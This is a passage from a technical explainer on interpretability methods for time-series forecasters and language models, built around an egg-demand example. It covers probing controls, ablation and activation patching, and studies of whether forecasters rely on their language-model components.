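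Demisse describes a feedback loop between the encoder's noise and the decoder. As σ approaches 1, the benefit from reconstruction can shrink faster than the pressure from the KL term, and this imbalance pushes σ still closer to 1. The proposed remedy gives the decoder less noise than the KL term is calculated for. On handwritten digits, it raised the number of active dimensions from 14 to 29 out of 30. The reported scores also improved, but the training objective is no longer a true lower bound, because the KL term penalizes less information than the decoder receives. At its strongest setting, the remedy also made samples from the prior worse, which is a serious drawback for forecasters that draw z from the prior.

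*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) still uses free bits, replacing each dimension's KL penalty with the larger of that KL and 0.5, so reducing the KL below 0.5 does not lower the loss. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) explains that this fits the training goal when the decoder gets information only through z, since active dimensions then improve reconstruction. A forecaster's decoder usually has the history as well, which may be why Kang's active dimensions did not help.

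Collapse can also increase forecast error when the decoder has no good substitute for z. *CLaST* (2026), a VAE for time-series forecasting, links collapse to forecasts that are too smooth and to a worse continuous ranked probability score, an error measure for probabilistic forecasts. It adds a loss that keeps the latents of different periods distinct, which improved both accuracy and calibration. The model CLaST builds on trains about 28 percent faster per epoch than CLaST does. The added loss assumes that the relationship between two observations depends only on how far apart they are in time, which may not hold when the regime changes.

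## Probing what a variable contains

A latent variable that avoids collapse varies with the data, but it may still follow the calendar instead of shortages. The egg forecaster's r is a single number, so the designer can compare it directly with the shelf records from the 20 branches. If the network spreads the regime over a hidden state of 64 numbers, the designer needs a probe to predict shortages from those numbers.

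### Building a probe

Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose the target, which here is whether staff recorded an empty egg shelf that week.
2. Collect the activations by running the trained forecaster on all 1,040 weeks, with its weights frozen, and saving the 64 numbers for each week.
3. Fit a linear reader, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and predicts a shortage if the sum exceeds a threshold.
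4. Test the reader on series it has not seen, for example by fitting it on 15 branches and testing it on the other five.

If the test weeks came from the same branches as the fitting weeks, the probe could score well by recognising branches that often run out. With only a few dozen shortages, 64 weights can also fit accidental patterns. A common remedy is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights.

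Because shortages are rare, a probe that never predicts one is right about 98 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the probe's accuracy on weeks with shortages and its accuracy on other weeks, so guessing scores 50 percent.

Most probes are linear because a more powerful probe could compute the answer itself. Even a weighted sum can recover information that is lost in a plain average, as in Foo and Chang's experiment with 32 gates.

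### Controls for a probe score

Suppose the probe reaches a balanced accuracy of 94 percent. Before interpreting that score, the designer should fit the same kind of probe to the raw inputs. A network cannot create information about shortages that its inputs lack, but it can make the information they contain easier for a probe to extract. If a probe on the raw daily sales scores almost as high, the network may only be passing them on.

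The second control is an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Random layers combine the inputs in many ways, and some combinations may reveal shortages by chance. If the probe scores as well on this copy as on the trained network, training did not produce the result.

The third control shuffles the labels and refits the probe. A complete shuffle shows what score chance would produce. A stricter version shuffles labels only within each month, which keeps the number of shortages in each month but changes which weeks had them. Suppose all shortages fell in December and the probe predicts a shortage in every December week. It would detect every shortage and be wrong about at most 8 percent of the weeks without one, for a balanced accuracy of at least 96 percent. Its score would be the same after the labels were shuffled within months.

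*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind for probes that predict success from a language model's hidden states. The control shuffles outcomes only among states at the same position, because success rates differ between positions. All 50 probes in the paper's main analysis beat this control.

The table gives invented scores for four forecasters, each with its own data. All the probes reach 94 percent, but only the last row supports the claim that training made shortages readable.

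| Forecaster | Trained network | Raw inputs | Untrained copy | Labels shuffled within months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 93 | 90 | 56 |
| B | 94 | 72 | 92 | 55 |
| C | 94 | 70 | 68 | 93 |
| D | 94 | 71 | 69 | 56 |

In A, the sales figures already show the shortages. In B, random layers are enough to make the shortages readable. In C, the probe probably reads the season, which the network can infer from earlier sales.

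In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control that measures how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

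A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's accuracy was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

Selectivity also differed more than accuracy between ELMo and an untrained network. Linear probes were 96.6 percent accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent accurate on the untrained network, but their selectivity was 31.4 and 20.6, respectively. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

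But selectivity does not isolate the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights and found much lower accuracy, so the control score also depends on the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. A control task therefore can't replace the comparisons with raw inputs and an untrained copy.

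### The controls applied to a real forecaster

Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, ran all these comparisons on Toto, a model that forecasts measurements from computer systems. They probed it for four properties of a time series and trained four other models to predict the same properties directly from the raw data. The scores are macro-F1, an average over categories, with 1 as a perfect score.

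| Property | Toto | Best model on raw data | Untrained Toto | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.486 |
| Type of measurement | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.321 |
| Part of the computer system | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.317 |
| Number of variables recorded together | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.217 |

Toto beat every control only for the first two properties. The third would have looked like a clear success if the only controls had been the untrained copy and the shuffled labels, but a model that used only the raw data did equally well. The raw-data models could use more complicated rules than the probe but had only 500 series to learn from, so Toto's advantage on the first two properties doesn't mean that the raw data lack the information.

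A probe score also has an upper limit. If eggs run out an hour before closing on Sunday, the daily sales may contain no trace of the shortage. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each score between a floor, which is what chosen simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what all the inputs can predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on transformers that combine the results of simulated studies. The scores are R², the share of the target's variance that a probe explains. On data unlike the training data, the score for one quantity the network should compute fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The score covered 78 percent of the range between floor and ceiling on familiar data and 82 percent on unfamiliar data, so it fell because the data were less informative,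 not because the network represented the quantity less well. With real data, investigators have to estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes the model look better than it is.

### Reading hidden volatility

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, probed forecasters for a hidden state that they knew exactly. They simulated returns on six assets, where each return is:

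return = exp(h/2) × random noise

The hidden state h is the logarithm of the variance of returns. It rises and falls in a cycle, with small random shocks, and each asset's h also affects the others. The forecasters received 21 past returns for each asset and predicted the next squared return, but were never given h. The main forecaster was a one-layer transformer. The comparison was a simpler feed-forward network that processed each asset separately.

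Huang and Wang trained both networks with two losses, the MSE and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which suits forecasts of variance. They fitted a linear probe with a ridge penalty to read the next value of h from the final activations, and they measured how closely the network's own output layer followed h. The table gives median R² over ten runs with a cycle of 365 steps.

| Network | Training loss | Probe | Output layer |
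|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | NLL | 0.907 | 0.898 |
| Transformer | MSE | 0.879 | 0.754 |
| Feed-forward | NLL | 0.899 | 0.890 |
| Feed-forward | MSE | 0.803 | 0.754 |

With MSE training, the transformer's activations contained more readable information about h than its output layer extracted. Replacing the output layer with a ridge readout lowered the transformer's MAE from 0.873 to 0.836 for a cycle of 30 steps, but only from 0.856 to 0.853 for 365 steps. The effect on MSE was mixed.

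Where h became readable depended on the length of the cycle. The transformer first converts an asset's returns into 64 weighted sums, then normalizes them by dividing by their overall magnitude. For a cycle of 365 steps, R² jumped from about 0 to 0.9 after normalization and then changed little. For cycles of 30 and 90 steps, a later feed-forward part of the layer raised R² substantially.

With a 21-step cycle, which matches the number of returns the network receives, R² was near zero before the network added a learned vector identifying each asset and about 1 afterward. Those vectors contain no returns, so the probe was probably recovering h largely from the asset's identity.

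Huang and Wang also fitted probes to normalized raw returns and to the weighted sums before normalization. Both had an R² of about zero, but this is a weak control. Volatility affects the size of returns, not their sign, so no weighted sum of returns could reveal it. The average of the 21 squared returns would be a fairer baseline.

They report no tests with an untrained copy of the network or with shuffled labels. The untrained copy matters because h might be readable without any training. Network layers usually add a constant to each weighted sum. When returns are large, normalization shrinks these constants along with everything else, so their size afterwards indicates volatility. This is probably how normalization reveals h, and a layer with random weights and constants could have the same property.

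In a causal test, Huang and Wang removed the part of the activations that lay along the probe's direction. For the 365-step cycle, forecast error increased most when they did this just after normalization. This is evidence that the forecast depends on something in that direction. Removing it after the attention or feed-forward stages had a negligible effect, although h was still readable there.

The negligible effects don't show that the later activations are unused. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted a probe's direction from networks trained on tasks such as counting brackets. In every case checked, a new probe fitted to the remaining activations was about as accurate as the original, so the deletion had not removed the information.

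### Which states are readable in Aionoscope

In *Aionoscope*, Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero (2026) tested a much wider range of hidden states. Their generator builds each series from one to three of 14 components, such as a trend, a sine wave, a spike or a sudden change of level. It records which components it used and up to 34 settings, such as the slope of a trend or the time of a spike. Chemeris and colleagues ran these series through 37 combinations of a frozen model and an adapter, the code that feeds in the series and extracts the activations. They averaged each layer's activations over the series and fitted linear probes.

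The components present were easy to identify from most systems, and 32 of the 37 had an average score above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The settings were harder to recover, and the best system had an average R² of 0.689. A probe given the true settings scored 0.999, which confirms that the probes could reproduce the settings when the features contained them directly. Simple statistics of the raw series scored between 0.274 and 0.525, depending on the length of the series.

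The next table shows R² for some of the settings when each series had three components. The best score is the highest across all systems and layers, chosen after seeing the results, so the median is a better guide to how much can be read from a typical system.

| Setting | Median system | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a sine wave | 0.907 | 0.968 |
| Size of a logarithmic trend | 0.891 | 0.983 |
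| Size of a level change | 0.579 | 0.720 |
| Height of a sine wave | 0.349 | 0.938 |
| Time of a level change | 0.297 | 0.674 |
| Time of a spike | 0.161 | 0.553 |
| Phase of a sine wave | 0.023 | 0.291 |
| Height of a spike | −0.014 | 0.105 |

Of these, the time of a level change is closest to the start of a new regime, and it was hard to read from most systems. The poor result for spike height may partly reflect its narrow range, from 0.8 to 1.2, which left little variation to explain. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) also found that trends and level shifts were readable in early layers. However, it ranked spectral properties among the least readable, whereas frequency was among the easiest settings to read in Aionoscope. Such results evidently depend on the models and test series.

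Aionoscope does not measure forecast error, so it can't show whether better forecasters have more readable states. Of the models built for forecasting, Toto had an average R² for settings of 0.552, TimesFM 0.381 and Chronos-2 0.365, and the last two scores are within the range of the simple statistics. Training a model to forecast therefore does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the process behind the series. MantisV2, which was not trained to forecast, scored highest, but the systems also differed in their data, design and input length.

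### Readable information that the model does not use

A good probe score, even with every control, shows only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then tested whether a probe could tell past from present tense in new sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent when the network had been trained on the same amount of data with both tenses.

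Much of this information came from the networks' word representations, which were learned in earlier training. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, still above the 50 percent expected from guessing. In an artificial task, they inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. The letter had nothing to do with the right answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

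In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from the activations of BERT, a language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. They fitted a probe, deleted its directions from the activations, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated this until linear probes did little better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

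| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could easily detect the start of a phrase, whereas always guessing the most common answer would be right only 59.3 percent of the time, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample. The result also depended on the task. When BERT had to predict words hidden from its input, as in its training, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9 percent.

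Toto, a forecasting model, shows a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Mavani and colleagues fitted a probe to predict whether a series was about to have a burst of extreme values. They then blended activations from series that were about to burst into those from series that were not. This usually raised the probe's prediction of a burst more than blending in activations from a random series did, but the forecasts were not consistently burstier. The random series could also have differed in ways other than whether a burst was coming. In a more closely matched test on another model, MOMENT, the probe's reading also changed, but forecast error, the outcome they tested, did not consistently improve.

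Even when a model uses the information, the probe may read it from a direction that has no effect on the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) re-examined the transformer in which Shai and colleagues had found ideal beliefs about a hidden state. A probe fitted without a ridge penalty read the beliefs almost perfectly, but moving the activations along its directions had virtually no effect on the network's predictions.

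The reason lies in how the probe sets its weights. For uncorrelated directions in the activations, the weight on each one is:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the direction + penalty)

Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1.6 with the target, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0005. Without a penalty, the probe's weights on them are 0.4 and 5, so it points mostly along the direction that barely varies. A penalty of 0.01 hardly changes the first weight but reduces the second to about 0.05. In the real network, 91.5 percent of the probe's squared weight was on one direction with almost no variance.

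With a suitable penalty, the probe's squared error in reading the beliefs was about 40 times larger, but moving along its directions changed the predictions almost as it should. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by testing these effects, so its success is partly due to selection. Still, the first probe's failure did not mean that the network ignored the beliefs. Testing the probes on held-out sequences would not have revealed the problem, because the first probe was also more accurate there.

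*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, in language models, removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

The layer where a probe is most accurate can also differ from the layer where interfering with the variable does the most harm. In one of Jiang's bracket-counting models, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction reduced the model's accuracy most at layer 7. A designer therefore can't rely on the best probe score alone to find where a forecaster uses the regime.

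### Information that a linear probe misses

A network can contain information that a linear probe fails to find. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied a network trained on moves in Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Linear probes predicted the colour of the disc on each square poorly, while small neural probes did much better. On a randomized network, the neural probes barely improved on the linear ones and had an error of about 26 percent, so their extra flexibility alone doesn't explain their success on the trained network.

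*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains the failure. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for colour would need to reverse its answer every turn. Linear probes worked well when the target was "mine" or "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) measured accuracies from 90.8 percent in the first layer to 99.5 percent in the last.

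A similar problem affects the phase of a wave in Aionoscope. The probes predicted phase as a number from 0 to 2π, although a wave with a phase just above 0 is almost identical to one just below 2π. Even if a layer held the sine and cosine of the phase perfectly, the best linear probe for this number would have an R² of only about 0.61. Probing for the sine and cosine would avoid the problem. Averaging activations over the whole series can also erase the time of an event, even if the activations at each step mark it clearly.

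Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probe result can be more meaningful than a positive one, since a model can't use information it doesn't have. Chemeris and colleagues give more weight to positive results, because a failed linear probe may have missed the information. The first view concerns whether the model uses the information, and the second whether the model contains it. A positive result is good evidence that the model contains the information, but not that it uses it. A negative result is evidence against both only if the probe could have read the information in any form available to the later layers. Those layers are usually nonlinear, so before concluding that the egg forecaster has no record of shortages, the designer should try other ways of coding the target and a small neural probe, with the same controls.

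## Removing, replacing or swapping the variable

To find out whether the forecast relies on r, the designer has to change r and see what happens to the forecast. The designer can change r in several ways, each of which tests something different.

| Change | Question it answers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Set the variable to 0 | What happens if its whole contribution disappears? | The later layers can handle a 0 |
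| Set it to its average | What is lost if it no longer differs between inputs? | The later layers can handle the average |
| Copy its value from another input | What is lost if it describes the wrong input? | The copied value makes sense beside the other activations |
| Delete it and retrain | Can a model forecast as well without it? | Nothing else about the model or its training changes |

Changing a variable's value inside a trained model tests whether that model relies on the variable. Retraining without the variable tests whether a model needs it, because the new model can learn to get the same information elsewhere.

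### Choosing a replacement value

Zeroing a variable is the simplest ablation, but it can greatly exaggerate how much a model relies on that variable. Suppose an activation a is 10.1 after a dry week and 9.9 after a wet one, and both kinds of week are equally common. Demand is 101 cartons after a dry week and 99 after a wet one. The network forecasts demand exactly by computing 10 × a.

| Value of a | Forecast after a dry week | Forecast after a wet week | Mean absolute error |
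|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 101 | 99 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average (10) | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| From a random week | 101 or 99 | 101 or 99 | 1 |

Zeroing a greatly overstates how much the forecast depends on the weather. Knowing the weather improves the forecast by only one carton. The other 99 cartons of error arise because a also supplies a constant of about 100, and the network has never had to forecast without it. Replacing a with its value from a random week, which researchers call resampling, keeps the constant and scrambles only the information about rain.

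Replacing the variable with its average also gives the right answer here, but the average can be a value that the model never produces. Suppose an activation b is −1 in half of all weeks and 1 in the rest, and the forecast is 100 × b². The forecast is then 100 whichever value b takes. Setting b to its average, 0, would lower the forecast to 0, while resampling b would correctly leave it at 100.

For the regime variable r, zero is an ordinary value, so the choice of replacement matters little. After a shortage with 40 cartons sold, the designer's formula gives a forecast of 40 if r is 0 and 41.2 if r is its average of 0.02. The errors are 60 and 58.8 cartons. Resampling r from random weeks also gives an average error of 58.8 cartons.

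Resampling can combine values that never occur together. If r and another variable q always agree in the data, copying r alone can give the later layers a pair of values they have never processed. The designer can reduce this problem by copying between similar weeks, such as two weeks with the same sales.

### Patching from a chosen second run

The investigator can choose a second input that differs from the first in a known way, rather than a random one. This is the interchange intervention described earlier, also called activation patching.

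For the egg forecaster, the designer could pair two weeks in which the store sold 40 cartons, one because of a shortage and the other because of a real drop in demand. Copying r from the shortage week into the low-demand week tests whether changing r is enough to raise the forecast from 40 to 100. Copying r in the opposite direction tests whether r is necessary for the forecast of 100 after a shortage. A forecaster can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

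### Backup pathways

Suppose the later layers combine r with q, which also detects shortages, to produce a shortage signal s:

s = r + max(0, q − r)

forecast = (1 − s) × last week's sales + s × usual demand

After a shortage, r and q are both 1, so the second term of s is 0 and the whole signal comes from r. If the designer sets r to 0, the second term rises to 1 and the forecast stays at 100. Removing r has switched on a backup pathway, so r appears to be unused. Removing only q doesn't change the forecast either. Removing both lowers the forecast to 40, an error of 60 cartons.

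The designer can expose the backup by removing r while holding the second term at its original value of 0. The forecast then falls to 40, which shows that it originally depended on r. The model used r to make the original forecast but would have forecast just as well without it, so whether r "matters" depends on the question.

Backups also occur in trained networks. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work by McGrath and others showing that patching whole components of a language model can miss their importance, because normally inactive later components compensate. Finding no effect from removing one variable is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it, unless the designer has also removed the likely substitutes.

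### Matched controls

Almost any disturbance inside a network changes its output a little, so a change in the forecast is not by itself evidence that the variable plays its intended role. The designer needs a control that disturbs the network by a similar amount without targeting the same information, such as deleting random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT.

Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, used matched controls on PatchTST, a forecaster that splits each series into short segments. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned list. An investigator can then delete one feature, rebuild the hidden state from the others and let the forecaster continue. Some features were available to every series, and each of the others to only one.

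Each selected feature followed a physical pattern, such as the slope or volatility of the input, and was paired with a control feature that followed such patterns less closely and was active about as often, within a factor of 1.4. On three datasets of electricity transformer records, deleting the selected shared features moved the forecasts 2.04, 2.05 and 2.40 times as much as deleting their controls. For private features the ratios were 2.97, 1.06 and 1.30, so on two of the datasets deleting them had little more effect than deleting the controls.

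The results for shared features are good evidence that the forecasts were more sensitive to the selected features than to the controls. But the controls were matched on how often a feature is active, not how strongly. If a selected feature were typically twice as strong as its control, deleting it could move the forecast about twice as far for that reason alone. A stricter control would scale both deletions to the same size. Liu and Xie also tested only a few selected features from one training run.

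### Critical features in the middle of Chronos

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, applied the same technique to Chronos-T5-Large, a general-purpose forecaster with 710 million weights. In 392 experiments, Mishra deleted single features from an early, a middle or the final layer of the model's 24-layer encoder, which processes the past data. Every deletion raised the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which means the forecasts got worse. Mishra also deleted up to 64 features cumulatively at each of these layers.

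| Encoder layer | Median rise from deleting one feature | Largest rise | CRPS from start to end of cumulative deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 → 21.54 |
| Middle | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 → 25.32 |
| Final | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 → 2.73 |

The most damaging deletions were in the middle layer, where the worst was about 30 times as harmful as the median. But the final layer had the largest share of features that Mishra could match to a recognisable pattern, such as a trend or a seasonal cycle (60 percent, against 26 percent in the middle layer). So the layer that is easiest to interpret is not the one that matters most to the forecast, just as the layer where a probe works best may not be the most important one.

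The 392 rises do not show that the model uses every feature tested, as Mishra concludes, because the experiments had no matched controls. In a larger run on the final layer, deleting any one of 200 features raised the CRPS by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average and 2.44 at most. Deleting all 200 cumulatively left it almost unchanged, from 3.59 to 3.58. This would be very surprising if each feature really lowered the CRPS by 2.37.

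The likely explanation is the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the hidden state. If Mishra compared each deletion with the original model, the measured effect of deleting any feature would also include the effect of the reconstruction error. Liu and Xie avoid this by comparing each deletion with a run that uses the full reconstruction.

A constant drop in accuracy can't explain the large differences between features in the middle layer, so there is stronger evidence that a few of them are critical. Mishra argues that Chronos relies mainly on detecting abrupt changes, because sudden rises in level were the most common recognisable pattern in that layer. But Mishra chose which features to delete by the size of their weights, not by their pattern. Comparing the effect of deleting the features with this pattern to that of deleting an equal number of matched others would test the claim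 directly.

### When single features barely matter

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, found much weaker effects in a small one-layer PatchTST. The study examined whether forecasters need superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Many researchers believe that language models do this. If the forecaster did too, a sparse autoencoder with a longer list of features should separate more of them and preserve the forecasts better.

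Yıldırım trained autoencoders with half as many features as the layer had activations, the same number, and four times as many. Across eight standard datasets and four forecast lengths, the change in forecast error differed by only 0.214 percent on average between the smallest and largest feature sets. Multiplying the ten most active features by five changed the forecasts by only 0.031 on average (MAE on standardised data). The small model was about as accurate as the published three-layer version on several datasets but clearly worse on Traffic. These results support the claim that a forecaster can do well on these benchmarks without detectable superposition.

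Setting all of the layer's activations to zero increased the MSE in 28 of 32 cases, by a median of 6.8 percent and by as much as 131 percent on electricity use. The layer therefore matters, and the small effect of changing its most active features does not show that the features are unused. Yıldırım suggests that the information may be spread out or redundant. It is also possible that the most active features are not the most influential, or that zeroing the layer increased the error partly by removing a constant it supplies, like the one in the weather example. Setting the activations to their average would preserve that constant and show how much of the increase in error comes from losing information.

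A shift of 0.031 is also hard to judge without a control. On the weather dataset, the shift at the shortest forecast length was 0.029, about 15 percent of the model's MAE of 0.199.

### Swaps that activate an unused pathway

Patching a direction learned by training, rather than a single activation, can suggest that a model uses a variable when it does not. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that copies its input x to its output through three activations:

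- h₁ = x, which the output ignores
- h₂ = 0, which the output multiplies by 2
- h₃ = x, which the output multiplies by 1

The output is therefore 2 × 0 + x = x. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5.

Now suppose the investigator patches the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, copying from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1. The patch raises the sum of h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5 exactly, although h₁ ordinarily has no effect and h₂ never changes. The parasite features described earlier depend on the same weakness.

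Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. They trained a direction in the eighth layer's feed-forward activations to carry the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7 percent, while patching all the activations at that location increased the preference by 8 percent. A large effect from patching part of the activations is suspect when patching all of them does not have a large effect.

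Their main test removes the part of the direction that doesn't change the output of the next weights, then repeats the patch. The patch's effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 percent. For a direction in the main stream of activations between layers, it fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent, so they consider that direction genuine.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject a correct answer. In the three-activation network, h₃ does carry the input. But part of the direction h₃ lies among the combinations that don't affect the output, because a rise of 2 in h₃ and a fall of 1 in h₂ cancel out. After the investigator removes that part, copying from input 5 into input 1 raises the output only to 1.8, so the test would label the correct direction an illusion.

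They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The suspicious patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they take as a failure to find the variable at all. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own. For a forecaster, partial effects count, since a shift of 30 cartons matters whether or not it crosses a threshold.

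A second experiment, on factual recall, trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only copy the answer for that pair. They recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on others.

The reply shows that failing Makelov and colleagues' test does not prove that a direction is an illusion. A successful patch is still not sufficient evidence of use, because patching along the combined direction reproduces the right output in the small network. Patching h₁, h₂ and h₃ one at a time gives the correct result in that network. The designer of the egg forecaster can likewise patch r on its own, because r is a single named number. If the regime is spread over many activations, the designer should compare patching the learned direction with patching the whole layer, and test the direction on new weeks.

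### Deleting a component and retraining

Suppose the designer deletes r and retrains the egg forecaster. If the new network learns to use q instead, its error may be no higher. In that case, a model doesn't need r to predict equally well, even if the original network relied on r completely.

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, ran this test on three forecasters built around language models: Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll. The forecasters' designers hoped that a model trained on sequences of words would also be good at sequences of numbers. Tan and colleagues either removed the language model or replaced it with one of two kinds of small untrained block, then trained the rest of the forecaster as before.

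Across 13 datasets and two error measures, one of the three simplified versions had the lowest error in all 26 comparisons with Time-LLM, 22 of 26 with CALF and 19 of 26 with OneFitsAll. The simplified versions also cut training and forecasting time up to a thousandfold. Starting the language model from random weights made no difference to accuracy.

These counts are biased towards the simplified versions, which had three chances to beat each original. If all four versions were equally good, the simplified ones would win about 19.5 of 26 comparisons by chance, so the OneFitsAll result is no better than chance. Removing the language model from Time-LLM without replacing it lowered the error in 16 comparisons, raised it in nine and left it unchanged in one. This is still strong evidence that these forecasters did not need their language models on these datasets, because a component that uses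 so much computation should clearly reduce the error.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability*, argue that retraining on small datasets hides what the language model can do. They compared GPT-2 with two networks of the same design, one trained on time series and one whose weights passed its input through mostly unchanged. When they froze all three and retrained only the layers before and after them on each dataset, the errors were similar, because the retrained layers could do most of the predicting themselves.

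They then trained those outer layers on about 100 million samples and tested the forecasters on datasets not used in training. On ETTh1, one of the electricity transformer datasets, the mean squared error was 0.802 with the pass-through network, 0.476 with GPT-2, and 0.417 with a network of the same design trained entirely on time series. GPT-2 therefore helped, though less than direct training did. The pass-through network does very little computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate what GPT-2 learned from text.

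Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, repeated the removal test with 8 billion observations from 62 datasets, seven of which they used only for testing. They trained forecasters with GPT-2, with the same network starting from random weights, and with no language model. The version with GPT-2's original weights had the lowest error in 71 percent of tests, compared with the third expected by chance. The table shows the MSE for some of the tests in which the language model stayed frozen.

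| Dataset | GPT-2 | Random weights | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ (unseen) | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |
| Wind (unseen) | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 |
| Exchange rates | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| ETTh1 | 0.447 | 0.471 | 0.438 |
| Traffic | 0.401 | 0.416 | 0.377 |

GPT-2 helped most on unseen datasets and where the data's distribution changed over time. On more stable datasets, such as ETTh1 and Traffic, removing GPT-2 still reduced the error. This fits Tan and colleagues' results, which mostly came from training and testing on the same dataset. However, the forecasters also received a written description of each dataset. The version without a language model presumably could not use the description, so some of GPT-2's advantage may come from it.

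Reviewers still disagree about the evidence. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) concludes that removing the language model gives equal or better accuracy at much lower cost. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and warns that a removal test that also changes the preprocessing or the amount of tuning compares two different systems.

These retraining results don't show how much a trained forecaster relies on its language model. Qiu and colleagues came closer to measuring this by adding a router, a learned switch that sends each segment of a series either through the language model or around it. Unlike the retrieval gates, which stayed near 0.5, the router's choices varied by dataset. With GPT-2 frozen, it sent 17 percent of segments through the model on ETTh1, where GPT-2 did not help, and 73 percent on ETTm2, where it did. But on ZafNoo, one of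 the unseen datasets, it sent 78 percent through even though the forecaster without a language model had lower error. Routing those segments around the language model, without retraining, would show whether the forecasts depend on it and whether they improve without it.

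## A test case: hidden reasoning steps in language models

Language models usually solve multi-step problems better if they write out the steps before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. Writing is slow, so some developers train models to do part of the work in vectors instead of words. These vectors are internal variables meant to hold intermediate results for the rest of the computation to use. Several groups have tested whether models use the vectors this way.

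### Reasoning in vectors

A language model normally turns its last hidden state into probabilities for the next word, picks a word, and takes that word as its next input. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead feeds the last hidden state straight back in as the next input. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, often five or six, and then the model writes its answer in words.

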